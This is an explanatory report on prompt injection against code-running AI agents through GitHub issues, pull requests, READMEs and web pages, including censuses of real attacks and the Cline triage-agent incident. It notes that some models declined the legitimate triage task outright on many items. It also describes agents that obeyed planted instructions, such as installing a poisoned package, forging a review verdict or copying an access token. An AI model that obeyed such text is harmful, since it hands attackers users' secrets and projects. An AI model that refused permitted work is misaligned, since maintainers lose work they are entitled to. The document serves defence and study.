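# Prompt injection through public code repositories and web pages against AI agents that can run code

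## How text from strangers reaches an agent that can run code

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that reads text and produces more text. The attacker writes text that the model will read, worded so that the model acts on it as though it came from the person in charge. If the software can only chat, the usual result is a wrong or embarrassing answer. The risk is greater with an agent, which is a language model that chooses and takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools it is connected to. A coding agent reads and edits software and can run commands on a computer. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. While working, these agents read bug reports, documentation, search results and other people's code, and anyone who wrote that text has a chance to influence what the agent does.

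Much of this reading happens on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. A repository holds a project's files and their history, and its README file introduces the project. Users report bugs or request features by filing an issue, which is a post with a comment thread. People propose changes to the code by submitting a pull request, which the maintainers review and accept or reject. Many projects also run a build pipeline (CI/CD), a set of automated jobs that test, review or publish code in response to events in the repository, such as a new pull request. These jobs often hold secrets (passwords, keys or access tokens) because publishing a release requires them. Some repositories also include an instruction file for agents, typically named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md.

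### The agent loop

A model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, builds its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. When a user types a request, the harness builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may touch, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and, last, the request. The model then outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, for instance to display a file. The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a final message, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

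Each round adds to the previous prompt without changing it, so a sentence that enters at the fourth tool call is still in the model's input at the fortieth, unless the conversation gets so long that the harness condenses it. The user may have typed only one line. Everything after that line came from the model or the tools, and in Bolin's example the tool returns a README.

### Instructions and data in one stream

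The harness can record exactly which words came from the user and which from a web page, but the model receives both in one sequence of tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Developers mark the parts of the sequence with role labels. Bolin gives the order of priority for OpenAI's models as system, developer, user, assistant. Tool output has its own label, which is supposed to mark material that the model may use but should never obey. These labels are also tokens in the same sequence, and whether they have any effect depends on what the model learned in training.

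The weakness became widely known in September 2022, after Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the translation and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so even when Goodside added a stern warning that the text might contain tricks. The programmer Simon Willison wrote up the example the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) and popularized the name "prompt injection". He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless website builds a database command by inserting a visitor's text directly into it, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can make the database execute it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command.

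Willison hoped for a language model with two such inputs, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since reached much the same view. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C, one of its technical directors, argued that a model has no inner category of "data" or "instruction" and only predicts the next token, so there may never be a complete fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that somebody with fewer privileges manipulates into acting for them, a flaw that programmers can usually repair in ordinary software.

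*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence that models confuse the roles of text. The researchers built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical web text inside different role labels, so that only the label could account for any difference. They then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labeled as user text, so style overrode the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they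 measured the most. The 2% rate means that models do often withstand a planted instruction, but they lack a boundary that holds regardless of wording.

Goodside typed his trick into the model himself, which makes it a direct prompt injection. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. The user plays no part in the attack, and the attacker needs no access to the user's machine or account. The researchers demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. When a user opened the chatbot in the browser's sidebar, it followed instructions on the current page that were invisible to human visitors. The researchers likened processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, meaning any command the operating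 system allows the account to run. This was mostly an analogy in early 2023, but it is a fair description of the worst case for an agent that can run commands.

Indirect injection also differs from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules. Indirect injection harms the user, but Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the risk, since a rude or reckless answer from a jailbroken model embarrasses only its vendor.

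### Why public sources are open

According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, people with read access can file an issue in any repository that has issues enabled. On a public repository, that means anyone with an account. This openness is deliberate, because projects learn about bugs from strangers, but maintainers can now restrict it. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes an option to limit pull requests to collaborators, the people with write access, or to turn them off. GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) describes an equivalent limit for issues, added in June. GitHub presents both as ways to manage unwanted contributions, but a project that uses them gives up reports and fixes from outsiders. Even with both limits in place, outsiders can still comment on pull requests that collaborators open.

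Anyone can publish a web page, and a search engine can deliver it to an agent whose user has never heard of the site. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that attackers could use search engine optimization to get their pages retrieved. An agent's maker may also instruct it to look for text written by strangers. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* recounts that Cursor's built-in instructions told the agent that issues and pull requests contain useful information and that it should fetch the full text of any that looked relevant. This is sensible advice for fixing bugs, but it means the agent can read an issue that the user never mentioned.

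An attacker needs little skill or access to put text in front of an agent. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) ranks attackers by what they can do. Those at the lowest level can post in repositories and publish web pages but cannot get into any private system, and they can still reach an agent through issues, code comments, documentation and search results.

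A person who checks a page may not see everything an agent reads there. GitHub users can hide text from the displayed page by putting it in an HTML comment (GitHub, *Basic writing and formatting syntax*), but the text stays in the source, which most agents read. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, list other methods, such as invisible characters and text that matches the background color. They found such attacks to be rare, about one in 3.3 million items, and fairly easy to counter. When they removed the HTML comments from the attacks they had collected, none of the five models they tested complied. However, a filter for hidden text does not stop a visible instruction that reads like an ordinary bug report.

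Who is at risk depends on who writes the text and whose agent reads it. Nakibly and Babo make this distinction for GitHub, and it also applies to the web.

| Source | Who can write it | Whose agent usually reads it | Usual victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| README file | The project's maintainers | Visitors' coding agents | A visitor |
| Issue and its comments | By default, anyone with an account | The maintainers' agents for sorting issues and fixing bugs | The project |
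| Pull request | By default, anyone with an account | The maintainers' review and pipeline agents | The project |
| Web page | Anyone who can publish one | Any agent that searches or browses | The agent's user |

The README row is riskier than it looks. A well-known project has little reason to attack its own users, but anyone can start a repository and become its maintainer, and an agent may find that repository while looking for a library. In the two middle rows, the danger is that an outsider can also start the agent. Nakibly and Babo describe agents that label new issues, comment on pull requests, or run commands inside a build pipeline, and an outsider can start many of these by opening an issue, even with no user present. The agent commonly holds an access token for the repository, and in a pipeline it can often reach the project's secrets too.

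### What running commands adds

Most tools that developers give to a model are narrow. Bolin's sample list includes one that looks up the weather from a latitude and a longitude, and an attacker who gains control of it can do little beyond requesting forecasts. The same list includes the shell, a program that runs typed commands. The list describes it in a few words as a tool that runs a command and returns the output. With the shell, an agent can read and delete files, install packages, change settings, contact other computers and start any program on the machine. It replaces hundreds of specific tools, including some that a developer might have hesitated to grant individually.

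NVIDIA defines a computer use agent as one that acts with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user. If the user can open a folder of private keys, so can a command that the agent issues, and the operating system does not distinguish that command from the user's own. A sandbox is an operating-system boundary that narrows this access by limiting the files and network addresses a process can reach. Bolin notes, however, that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

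In work they presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, NVIDIA researchers created a fake software library and filed an issue claiming that one of its features was broken. The issue included a command that would supposedly reproduce the error. When a user asked for help with open issues, Anthropic's demonstration agent for computer use, which came with a warning to run it only in isolation, ran the command. Cursor's agent, by contrast, recognized an attempt to download and run remote code, told the user about the risk and stopped.

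So the researchers moved the harmful code into the installation script of a package, and submitted a pull request that added the package to the library's dependencies, the outside software a project needs to run. A user then asked Cursor to review the open pull requests. The agent fetched the proposed change and installed the dependencies to test it, which ran the harmful code. Installing dependencies is a routine step in reviewing software, so this second version didn't need any text that looked like an order to the model. A defense that only searches text for suspicious instructions would miss it.

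Willison's rule of thumb, from a 2025 essay, is that an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. A shell with network access tends to supply the first and last of these, so an agent that has one meets all three conditions once it reads a stranger's text. The private data is whatever the user's account can read, which on a developer's computer usually includes source code and secrets. Any connection to another machine can serve as the outward channel. Willison notes that a single web request is enough, even one that loads an image, and OpenAI treats a web page's address as a possible leak because an agent can put private data into the address it requests.

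The rule covers only exfiltration, which means sending private data to a place the attacker can read. A shell command can also delete files without a network connection, or add a flaw to code that the user later publishes. A better measure of the full harm is David C's, which is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

### From a bug report to an unwanted command

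In an example from OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a user gives Codex a link to an issue and asks for a fix. In Willison's account, the issue describes a failing script and includes a request to run it and provide the output; the script would send the project's latest change to an outside server. The following case is similar but harmless. It involves a web search instead of a link, and the unwanted command only creates an empty file on the user's desktop.

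1. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a crash that occurs when a program reads dates with two-digit years. The harness adds the request to a prompt that also lists a web search tool and a shell. The developer could end the story here by switching web search off, and the agent would then have to work from the repository and from what the model learned in training.

2. The model asks for the relevant file, then for a search on the error message. One result is a discussion page by an unknown author that happens to match the message well. An allowlist, a list of the only permitted destinations, could confine the agent to official documentation. The developer would lose the forum post that actually solves the problem, and an allowlist that includes GitHub still lets in every stranger's issue.

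3. The harness appends the page to the prompt. Amid some useful advice about dates, the page has a line telling automated assistants to create a certain empty file on the desktop before they attempt the fix. A filter might catch the line. Alternatively, the harness could give the page to a second model that has no tools and pass on only a restricted answer, as designs that separate reading from acting do.

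4. The model produces a tool call with the command that creates the file. Training can make this less likely. It is also the only defense in the sequence that relies wholly on the model's own judgment.

5. The harness receives the call and can ask the developer for approval. An empty file looks innocent, and a developer who has already approved thirty commands that afternoon may well approve this one. A sandbox that allows writing only inside the project folder would block the command however it was worded.

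6. The output returns to the prompt, and the agent goes on to repair the bug. Its final message may not mention the file. Had the command instead read a secret and tried to send it away, a limit on outgoing connections would have been the last chance to stop it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a limit for the company's own staff: Codex can reach expected destinations, and unfamiliar ones need approval.

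People disagree more about how much of an agent's freedom to give up for these options than about the options themselves. NVIDIA's researchers advise designers to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model's output. They consider predefined workflows safest. Where those are too restrictive, they recommend requiring human approval for sensitive commands or, if the agent must work unsupervised, running it in a separate virtual machine with little access to the network or private data. David C likewise prioritizes safeguards that don't depend on a model over attempts to keep malicious text out. He also repeats a rule from a public exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, the agent handling the developer's request would lose access to the shell as soon as it opened the discussion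 page. The empty file would not be created, but the agent could no longer run the program to check whether its repair worked.

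## A census of hidden instructions on GitHub and on the web

NVIDIA's researchers and Greshake and colleagues attacked agents to show that prompt injection was possible. Nobody had measured at scale how often strangers try it in earnest on GitHub until November 2026, when Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, published a count.

The researchers downloaded the title and text of every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June through September 2026, about 95 million in all. A public archive of GitHub events supplied roughly 47.6 million more items, for a total of 142.7 million. The archive items went back to August 2025 and included comments and reviews, which the download lacked. But the archive is incomplete, and by August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the download. The researchers also fetched the README files of the two million repositories with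 the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

### Searching for concealment

Nakibly and Babo first searched one month of issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they excluded the output of AI review tools and anything by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of them were false positives. These included 53 ordinary uses of phrases such as "new instructions", 29 vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 tests of software meant to catch injections. Many programmers discuss prompt injection on GitHub, so a phrase search mostly returns their discussions, and it misses attacks that are worded differently or written in another language.

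So the researchers searched for hidden text instead. In issues, pull requests and comments, their detector looked only for HTML comments. After they discarded the markers that known bots leave, 4.9 million items (3.4%) still had hidden text. Most of it was benign and consisted of notes to human editors, commented-out passages and traces of other software.

Two language models then sorted this material. A fast one, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, read each title and its hidden text and flagged anything that might be aimed at an AI agent, with instructions to flag when unsure. It flagged 34,448 items. A stronger one, gpt-5.6-terra, reviewed these with more context and kept 13,141. Because the text might contain attacks on the models reading it, the researchers fenced it off with markers and told both models never to follow it. The precaution was warranted, because luna later turned out to be the only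 model in their tests that the real attacks could steer. If an instruction had kept luna from flagging it, no later step would have restored it to the count.

Most of the 13,141 came from project templates, which neither model had access to. Many projects give contributors a template with headings and guidance, and put the guidance in HTML comments so that it doesn't show in the finished post. GitHub copies the template into each new issue or pull request. If a template tells agents to identify themselves, that line appears in every pull request in the project, as though each contributor had hidden it there. The researchers fetched every version of the projects' templates since August 2025 and compared them with the hidden text. In 7,890 cases, or 60%, the template accounted for all of the hidden text.

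Reviewers went through the remaining 5,251 items by hand, looking at the whole post, the repository and sometimes its code, and kept 2,281. The models had done worst on attacks, the category that matters most. They had labeled 1,019 of these items as attacks, and the reviewers upheld 32. The reviewers also found 11 attacks that the models had put in another category, which brought the total to 43. The models' count was about 24 times as high.

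### Four uses of hidden text

Nakibly and Babo define an attack as hidden text that tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. Whether an instruction is an attack therefore depends on more than its wording. For example, a project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring it, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking the project. Under this definition, the 2,281 findings fall into four groups.

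| Use | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration: a project's messages to its own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims an issue so that the project's other agents leave it alone |
| Content override: steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request that the AI reviewer comment in Japanese |
| Defensive text: restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | An order to leave a section of the form to humans |
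| Attack | 43 | 2% | A request for the agent's access token |

The largest group, which the researchers had not expected, was hidden messages that agents use to coordinate with each other. In the project aidevops, for example, several agents work through the same issues. An agent posts a hidden claim on an issue, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim takes the issue. Between June and September 2026, the rate of such messages in new issues and pull requests rose fivefold, and the number of projects using them grew from 11 to 69. Five projects account for 56% of the total.

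These messages are plain text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can post an identical one. Nakibly and Babo found 47, in ten projects, that record that a change is approved or ready to merge, or that a check was skipped. An attacker would presumably forge those first. The researchers did not examine whether the software that reads the messages checks who wrote them, and they saw no attack that copied a marker a project really uses.

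Most of the defensive texts are mild. In the four-month download, 56% told agents to keep out of a section meant for a person to fill in, and about a third asked agents to identify themselves. Only 4% were traps, such as a line asking any automated agent to put three robot emojis in the title. Content override is also mostly routine, though one project, screenpipe, asks agents to add its promotional header to every source file they create, even in other people's projects.

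Among the two million README files, 107 repositories had hidden text for agents and four had attacks. The four attacks used only two texts, each found in a repository and its renamed copy. One was an instruction for language models to buy a digital token. The other was an instruction for coding agents to carry out a long download and training procedure without asking the user to confirm. The researchers also checked 250,000 READMEs from repositories created in one week of October 2026, because attackers might prefer obscure throwaway projects, and found no attacks.

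### Whom the attackers chose

Of the 43 attacks outside README files, 39 were in issues and four in pull requests. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Eleven of the other 24 came from one account, which filed the same bait issue in eleven of its own repositories. The issue required any agent that took the job to star all the account's repositories, follow the account and copy the project before fixing anything. Without those eleven, 19 of the remaining 32 attacks were in the six companies' repositories.

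Nakibly and Babo found that 24 attacks targeted a particular agent that the project ran. In 17 of them, it was the agent that sorts new issues. Nine used the real names of the agent's tools or output fields. Those names appear only in the project's workflow files, which anyone can open on a public repository, so these attackers had read the files first.

Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets. The most elaborate appeared in July 2026 in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Its visible text was a bug report about keys that contain special characters. In hidden text, the attacker claimed that the project's agent for spotting duplicate issues was in a maintenance mode and told it to copy its GitHub access token to a place where a later step of the job might publish it.

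Sixteen attacks, including the bait issues, tried to make the agent do work for the attacker. One unusual case involved Kings Herald, a small game bot on the chat service Discord, whose owner has a coding agent build the features that players request. One player requested a new command with a hidden bonus of a million points for that player, and suggested that the agent not mention the bonus during review. The attack relied on the agent treating a user's request as its specification, and needed no technical trick.

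The other eight tried to forge an agent's verdict. In Microsoft's agent-framework repository, a fake official note said that an issue had already passed review, so the sorting agent should report a pass.

Some of the attackers were probably security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers favor for proving that an injection works, and several of the targeted projects pay for reports of flaws. Nakibly and Babo counted these attacks anyway, because the same services can receive real secrets. They excluded only tests that could do no harm and were recognizable as tests. The attackers used established accounts, with a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack among those that still existed.

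On November 10, 2026, the researchers looked up all 43 attacks again and found 34 intact, one edited and eight gone. Seven of the eight were bait issues that disappeared when their author deleted the repositories. Only one of the targeted projects, Microsoft's wassette, had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent searching old reports for duplicates can still read it.

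### Replaying the attacks

The census counts attempts and does not record whether any agent obeyed. To estimate how often agents would obey, Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 attacks to five models offline. Each model received the title and full text of the item, and a short prompt telling it to act as the kind of agent the attacker was targeting. It could call dummy tools to run a command, read a file, add labels or post a comment, but these four tools only recorded the request. The researchers then repeated every run with the HTML comments removed, and counted an attack as successful only if the model took the attacker's action with the hidden text and not without it.

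| Model | Attacks carried out (of 43) | Injection pointed out | No answer, hidden text present | No answer, hidden text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out seven attacks fully and one in part. It followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict but only four of the 19 attempts at theft, perhaps because a false label looks more like the agent's normal output than printed secrets do. Seven of the eight successes were against the issue-sorting role. Projects that run an agent on every new issue have good reason to pick a small, cheap model, so the weakest model tends to get the job most exposed to attack.

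The Claude models carried out no attacks, but Opus returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet none to 16, so the legitimate task in those items went undone too. Such refusals would be enough for an outsider who only wants to keep an agent from sorting a project's issues. Haiku often finished the task and pointed out the injection. Removing the hidden text cut the refusals to six for Opus and four for Sonnet, so the filter recovered useful work in addition to stopping attacks. Something in the visible text apparently caused the remaining refusals.

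The zeros deserve some caution. The researchers tested each model once on each attack, judged multistep attacks on the first step alone, and used prompts that only approximated those of the real projects. Eleven of the 43 texts were also near copies. Even with 43 independent attacks, a model that fell for one in thirty on average would fall for none about a quarter of the time.

### Filtering by format or by author

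Removing HTML comments reduced luna's eight successes to zero. According to GitHub, Copilot cloud agent, its service for assigning issues to an agent, already filters out HTML comments in issues and pull request comments before the agent sees them. The filter takes little compute and does not depend on recognizing an attack, but applied to everything in the census, it would delete 52 harmless messages for each attack, including those in which a project's agents claim tasks to avoid duplicating work.

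Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering hidden text by author, removing what outsiders write and keeping what the project's own members and bots write. Copilot cloud agent does some of this too, since it never sees comments from users who lack write access. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents in a project's automated jobs, has a more elaborate version. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that attackers can always rephrase a payload or spread it over several fields, so a filter that judges wording needs endless adjustment, and a strict one starts to block honest posts. Filtering by author avoids this problem because an author's relationship to the project is harder to fake.

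The system assigns each item a level of trust. Merged code ranks highest, followed by posts from owners, members and collaborators, then posts from contributors, and finally posts from people with no history in the project. A gateway between GitHub and the agent removes everything below the chosen level, including visible text, before the model receives it. GitHub's default for public repositories lets the agent see only merged code and posts from owners, members, collaborators and a few trusted bots and users.

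An agent that sorts incoming bug reports can do very little under that default, because most of the reports come from outsiders. GitHub advises a lower level for such jobs, and its example maintenance agent, repo-assist, overrides the default to see issues from contributors and first-time contributors. Even then, the agent can't see issues from users with no earlier connection to the project, and many people who report bugs have none. A maintainer can let a single issue through by adding a label, but then a person has to read each new report before the agent does, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

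Even at the looser level, an author filter should have stopped most of the 30 attacks, out of 43 in the census, that came from someone other than the repository's owner. In 29 of these, the account had no association with the project, and the account behind the other no longer exists. The remaining 13 attacks came from the owner's account. Eleven of them were the bait issues, which targeted visiting agents, and a filter that trusts the repository's owner would not protect those visitors. The filter also has a gap when the account that posts a request doesn't belong to the person who wrote it, as with Kings Herald, a bot that files issues on behalf of its players.

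GitHub's labels for authors are imperfect too, since it lists a member of an organization as only a contributor if the membership is private. In the census, contributors whom the researchers identified as project leads had written 299 of the 1,519 orchestration messages. A strict filter would hide those messages unless the project individually named their writers as trusted. GitHub Next also concedes that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account inherits the maintainer's trust.

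### Hidden instructions on the open web

GitHub can rank authors because it records who maintains each project, but an agent reading the open web has no such record. People who hide instructions on the web also mostly have different aims from those who do so on GitHub. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases. They mainly used the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplemented by targeted searches through Censys and Shodan, which index internet servers. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

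Nakibly and Babo compare this rate, about 13 per million pages, with their own 16 per million items. The two rates are of the same order of magnitude, but the comparison is rough. The web figure counts injections rather than pages, and includes those from the two extra services. Common Crawl alone had about 9,700 pages with injections, or roughly eight per million. The web study also relied on matching phrases, the method that had failed on GitHub. Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound because this method misses disguised, non-English and unfamiliar wording.

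The motives on the web differ from those on GitHub. Nearly 8,900 of the web injections were meant to disrupt any AI system that read the page, usually by demanding nonsense or endless repetition. About 4,100 told AI companies not to use personal information or copyrighted work, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for instance by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a certain phrase. Some 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. One injection can have several purposes. Only 13 were meant to extract data, compared with 19 of the 43 attacks on GitHub. The main targets on the web are crawlers and scrapers, which collect pages and generally have little worth stealing, while the agents on GitHub often hold access tokens.

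Much of the web material is also boilerplate, with 54 templates covering 95% of it. About half is in HTTP headers, the information a server sends along with a page. Browsers don't display headers, and a model receives them only if its harness passes them on.

To see how long the injections last, Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then, though this figure leaves out injections that appeared and vanished in between. In January 2026, the researchers reloaded the pages that had injections in ordinary page elements. About a third of the injections were gone, often because a listing had expired or a form had changed.

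They also asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats. When the models received plain text, 3.9% of the injections worked (8% for small models), compared with 1.1% when the page's HTML code was left in. Plain text did worse because the conversion kept hidden passages but removed the signs that they were hidden, so they read like the rest of the page. HTML's rate was lower partly because long pages overwhelmed some models, which then gave no usable answer. In six cases a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. Summarizing a page is much less risky than running commands, and these rates don't carry over to coding agents.

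Google reached a similar view of the web in *AI threats in the wild*, from April 2026. Its staff searched several editions of Common Crawl for phrases common in prompt injections, had the company's Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most raw matches were again educational material about prompt injection. The rest were largely pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests to AI summarizers and attempts to keep AI agents away. One page lured agents to an address that streamed endless text. A few sites had commands that would delete the files on a user's machine, though Google thought them unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could represent a handful of pages or thousands.

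### What the low numbers leave out

The rate of one hidden attack per 3.3 million GitHub items does not measure an agent's chance of encountering one. Nobody knows how many of the 142.7 million items were read by an agent, and attackers do not choose their targets at random. The Gemini CLI repository alone received four of the attacks between March and August 2026. Its maintainers would learn very little from an average that includes millions of repositories where no agent runs.

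The more serious gap is visible text, which Nakibly and Babo did not count. Hiding an instruction only helps against human readers, and an agent that starts work as soon as an issue opens may finish before any person has looked. Microsoft (2026) found both hidden and visible instructions while watching public repositories that use agents from several vendors. One attacker had put the instruction in an HTML comment. Another had disguised it as a feature request for diagnostics, with a series of steps that ended in a proposed change to the project's documentation. The agent made the edit. If anyone had merged it, the attacker's code would have run in the browsers of people reading the site. The repository was a copy of a larger project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

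The census also excludes code, commit messages and instruction files. It found no attacks in comments, but it covered only the small sample of comments in the archive. None of these counts would have included NVIDIA's poisoned dependency, which contained no instruction to the model.

There is little firm evidence about the trend. Excluding the bait issues, the four-month download contains four attacks in June, five in July, eight in August and four in September, too few to show a direction. Khodayari and colleagues note that most injections on the web are fixed strings not tailored to a particular agent, and warn against assuming that today's modest success rates won't rise. Google's staff saw few signs that attackers had adopted the stronger methods researchers published in 2025, but they expect that to change.

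A maintainer can take precautions without knowing the true rate. Nakibly and Babo advise projects to give an issue-labeling agent no secrets and no write access beyond the labels, and to avoid giving it a shell. The agent needs almost none of this to label issues, and without it a successful injection can cause little more than a wrong label. An agent that fixes bugs cannot work under the same limits, because it has to edit the code and run it.

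## Issue text that reached automated agents: Cline and GitHub Agentic Workflows

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs as a code editor extension or a command-line program. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added another agent to the project's own repository to triage new issues by reading and sorting them and posting a first reply. They gave this agent a shell, and Nakibly and Babo later advised projects not to give agents one for such jobs. About eight weeks after December 21, someone used a compromised Cline token to publish an altered version of the command-line program.

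The two main accounts of the incident are Cline's *Post-mortem* and *Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw.

### From an issue title to a publishing token

The triage agent was Anthropic's Claude, running as a job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running build pipelines. Cline had configured the job to start whenever any GitHub user opened an issue. The job pasted the issue's title into the model's prompt, so a stranger could write part of the agent's instructions. A filter for hidden text would not have caught instructions placed in the title, because titles are visible.

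Khan describes an attack in four steps:

1. The attacker opens an issue with a title that persuades the agent to install a package, supposedly as preparation for its work. The package has an installation script, which runs before the model can inspect it. NVIDIA's poisoned dependency worked in the same way.

2. The attacker can now run commands in the triage job, but the job holds little worth stealing. Its GitHub token can only read the repository and write to issues, and the one secret within direct reach is the project's key for using Claude. The attacker therefore turns to the build cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that later jobs run faster. Every job on the project's main branch can read and write this cache, even a job that was never set up to use it.

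3. The attacker cannot overwrite an existing cache entry. However, GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when the cache exceeds its size limit, so the attacker can fill it with junk and then store altered files under the names that another job expects. GitHub used to clear the excess once a day. In November 2025 it began to do so immediately, and since then a single run of the triage job has been long enough.

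4. The nightly release job, which publishes a test version of Cline at about 2 a.m. UTC, loads the altered files and runs them. This job holds the tokens for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and for two stores of editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX.

Cline's tokens for publishing test versions could also publish official releases. The extension stores tie a token to a publisher and npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release. Someone who reviewed only the triage job would have seen modest GitHub permissions and could easily have missed the connection to the release tokens.

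### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

Khan tested only the first step. He copied the Cline repository and ran the triage job with his own key. The agent installed his package in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, which is much larger than the small, cheap model that the attack worked on in Nakibly and Babo's replays. Khan inferred the remaining steps from Cline's public workflow files and from his use of the same cache technique in earlier reports to other projects.

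How the attacker got in is less certain. Khan noticed that several nightly release runs between January 31 and February 3, 2026 had failed in a way typical of his own public tool for cache attacks. He concluded that someone had tampered with the cache, but could not tell whether they had got in through the triage agent, which he considered the most obvious path. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the attacker exploited the same flaw. This is the most likely explanation, and Cline's post-mortem also presents the triage job as the origin. But neither Cline nor Khan identifies an issue that the attacker filed. Their evidence shows that the attacker had a token that the flaw could have exposed.

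Khan had reported the flaw privately on January 1. Over the next five weeks he sent further emails and a message to Cline's chief executive, and got no substantive answer. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes. If the attacker obtained the token through the cache tampering, the theft came before Khan's publication.

Cline began replacing its credentials on February 9, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. It didn't notice the mistake because the npm management page it checked showed no active tokens. On February 10, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, and forwarded the information to Cline. The company replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

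### Eight hours on npm

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, numbered 2.3.0. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later, at 11:23 a.m., marked the altered one as obsolete a few minutes after that, and revoked the right token. ThreatCluster's *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised, Installs OpenClaw on Developer Machines*, a summary of reporting by The Register, reports over 4,000 downloads. Automated jobs also download packages, so the number of people affected was probably lower.

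The attacker had changed the version number and added one instruction, which made npm install a second program, OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) describes OpenClaw as an autonomous agent that users run on their own machines. Cline's own program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release. Cline said that the attacker delivered no malicious code and took no user data, and that OpenClaw posed no security risk because it was a legitimate project. The last claim is too generous, because an agent that can act on a computer is something the owner should consider before installing, and these owners had not chosen to install it.

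The outcome was mild because the attacker chose a mild payload. An installation script runs with the user's own privileges, so the attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole keys or source code. The people who installed version 2.3.0 had no part in triaging Cline's issues, and most had presumably never seen them. They could be affected without running an agent, because the attack reached them as ordinary altered software. Defending their own agents against prompt injection would not have helped.

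An altered editor extension could have done far more damage. Khan cites Cline's figure of five million installs, and editors can update extensions automatically. Cline had replaced the tokens for both extension stores on February 9. Its later audit found no unauthorized version of the extension, and no unauthorized npm release other than 2.3.0.

Cline had told Khan that a maintainer had to approve each production release, which helped reduce its exposure. But that rule applied only to Cline's own release process, which someone with the npm token could bypass to publish a release.

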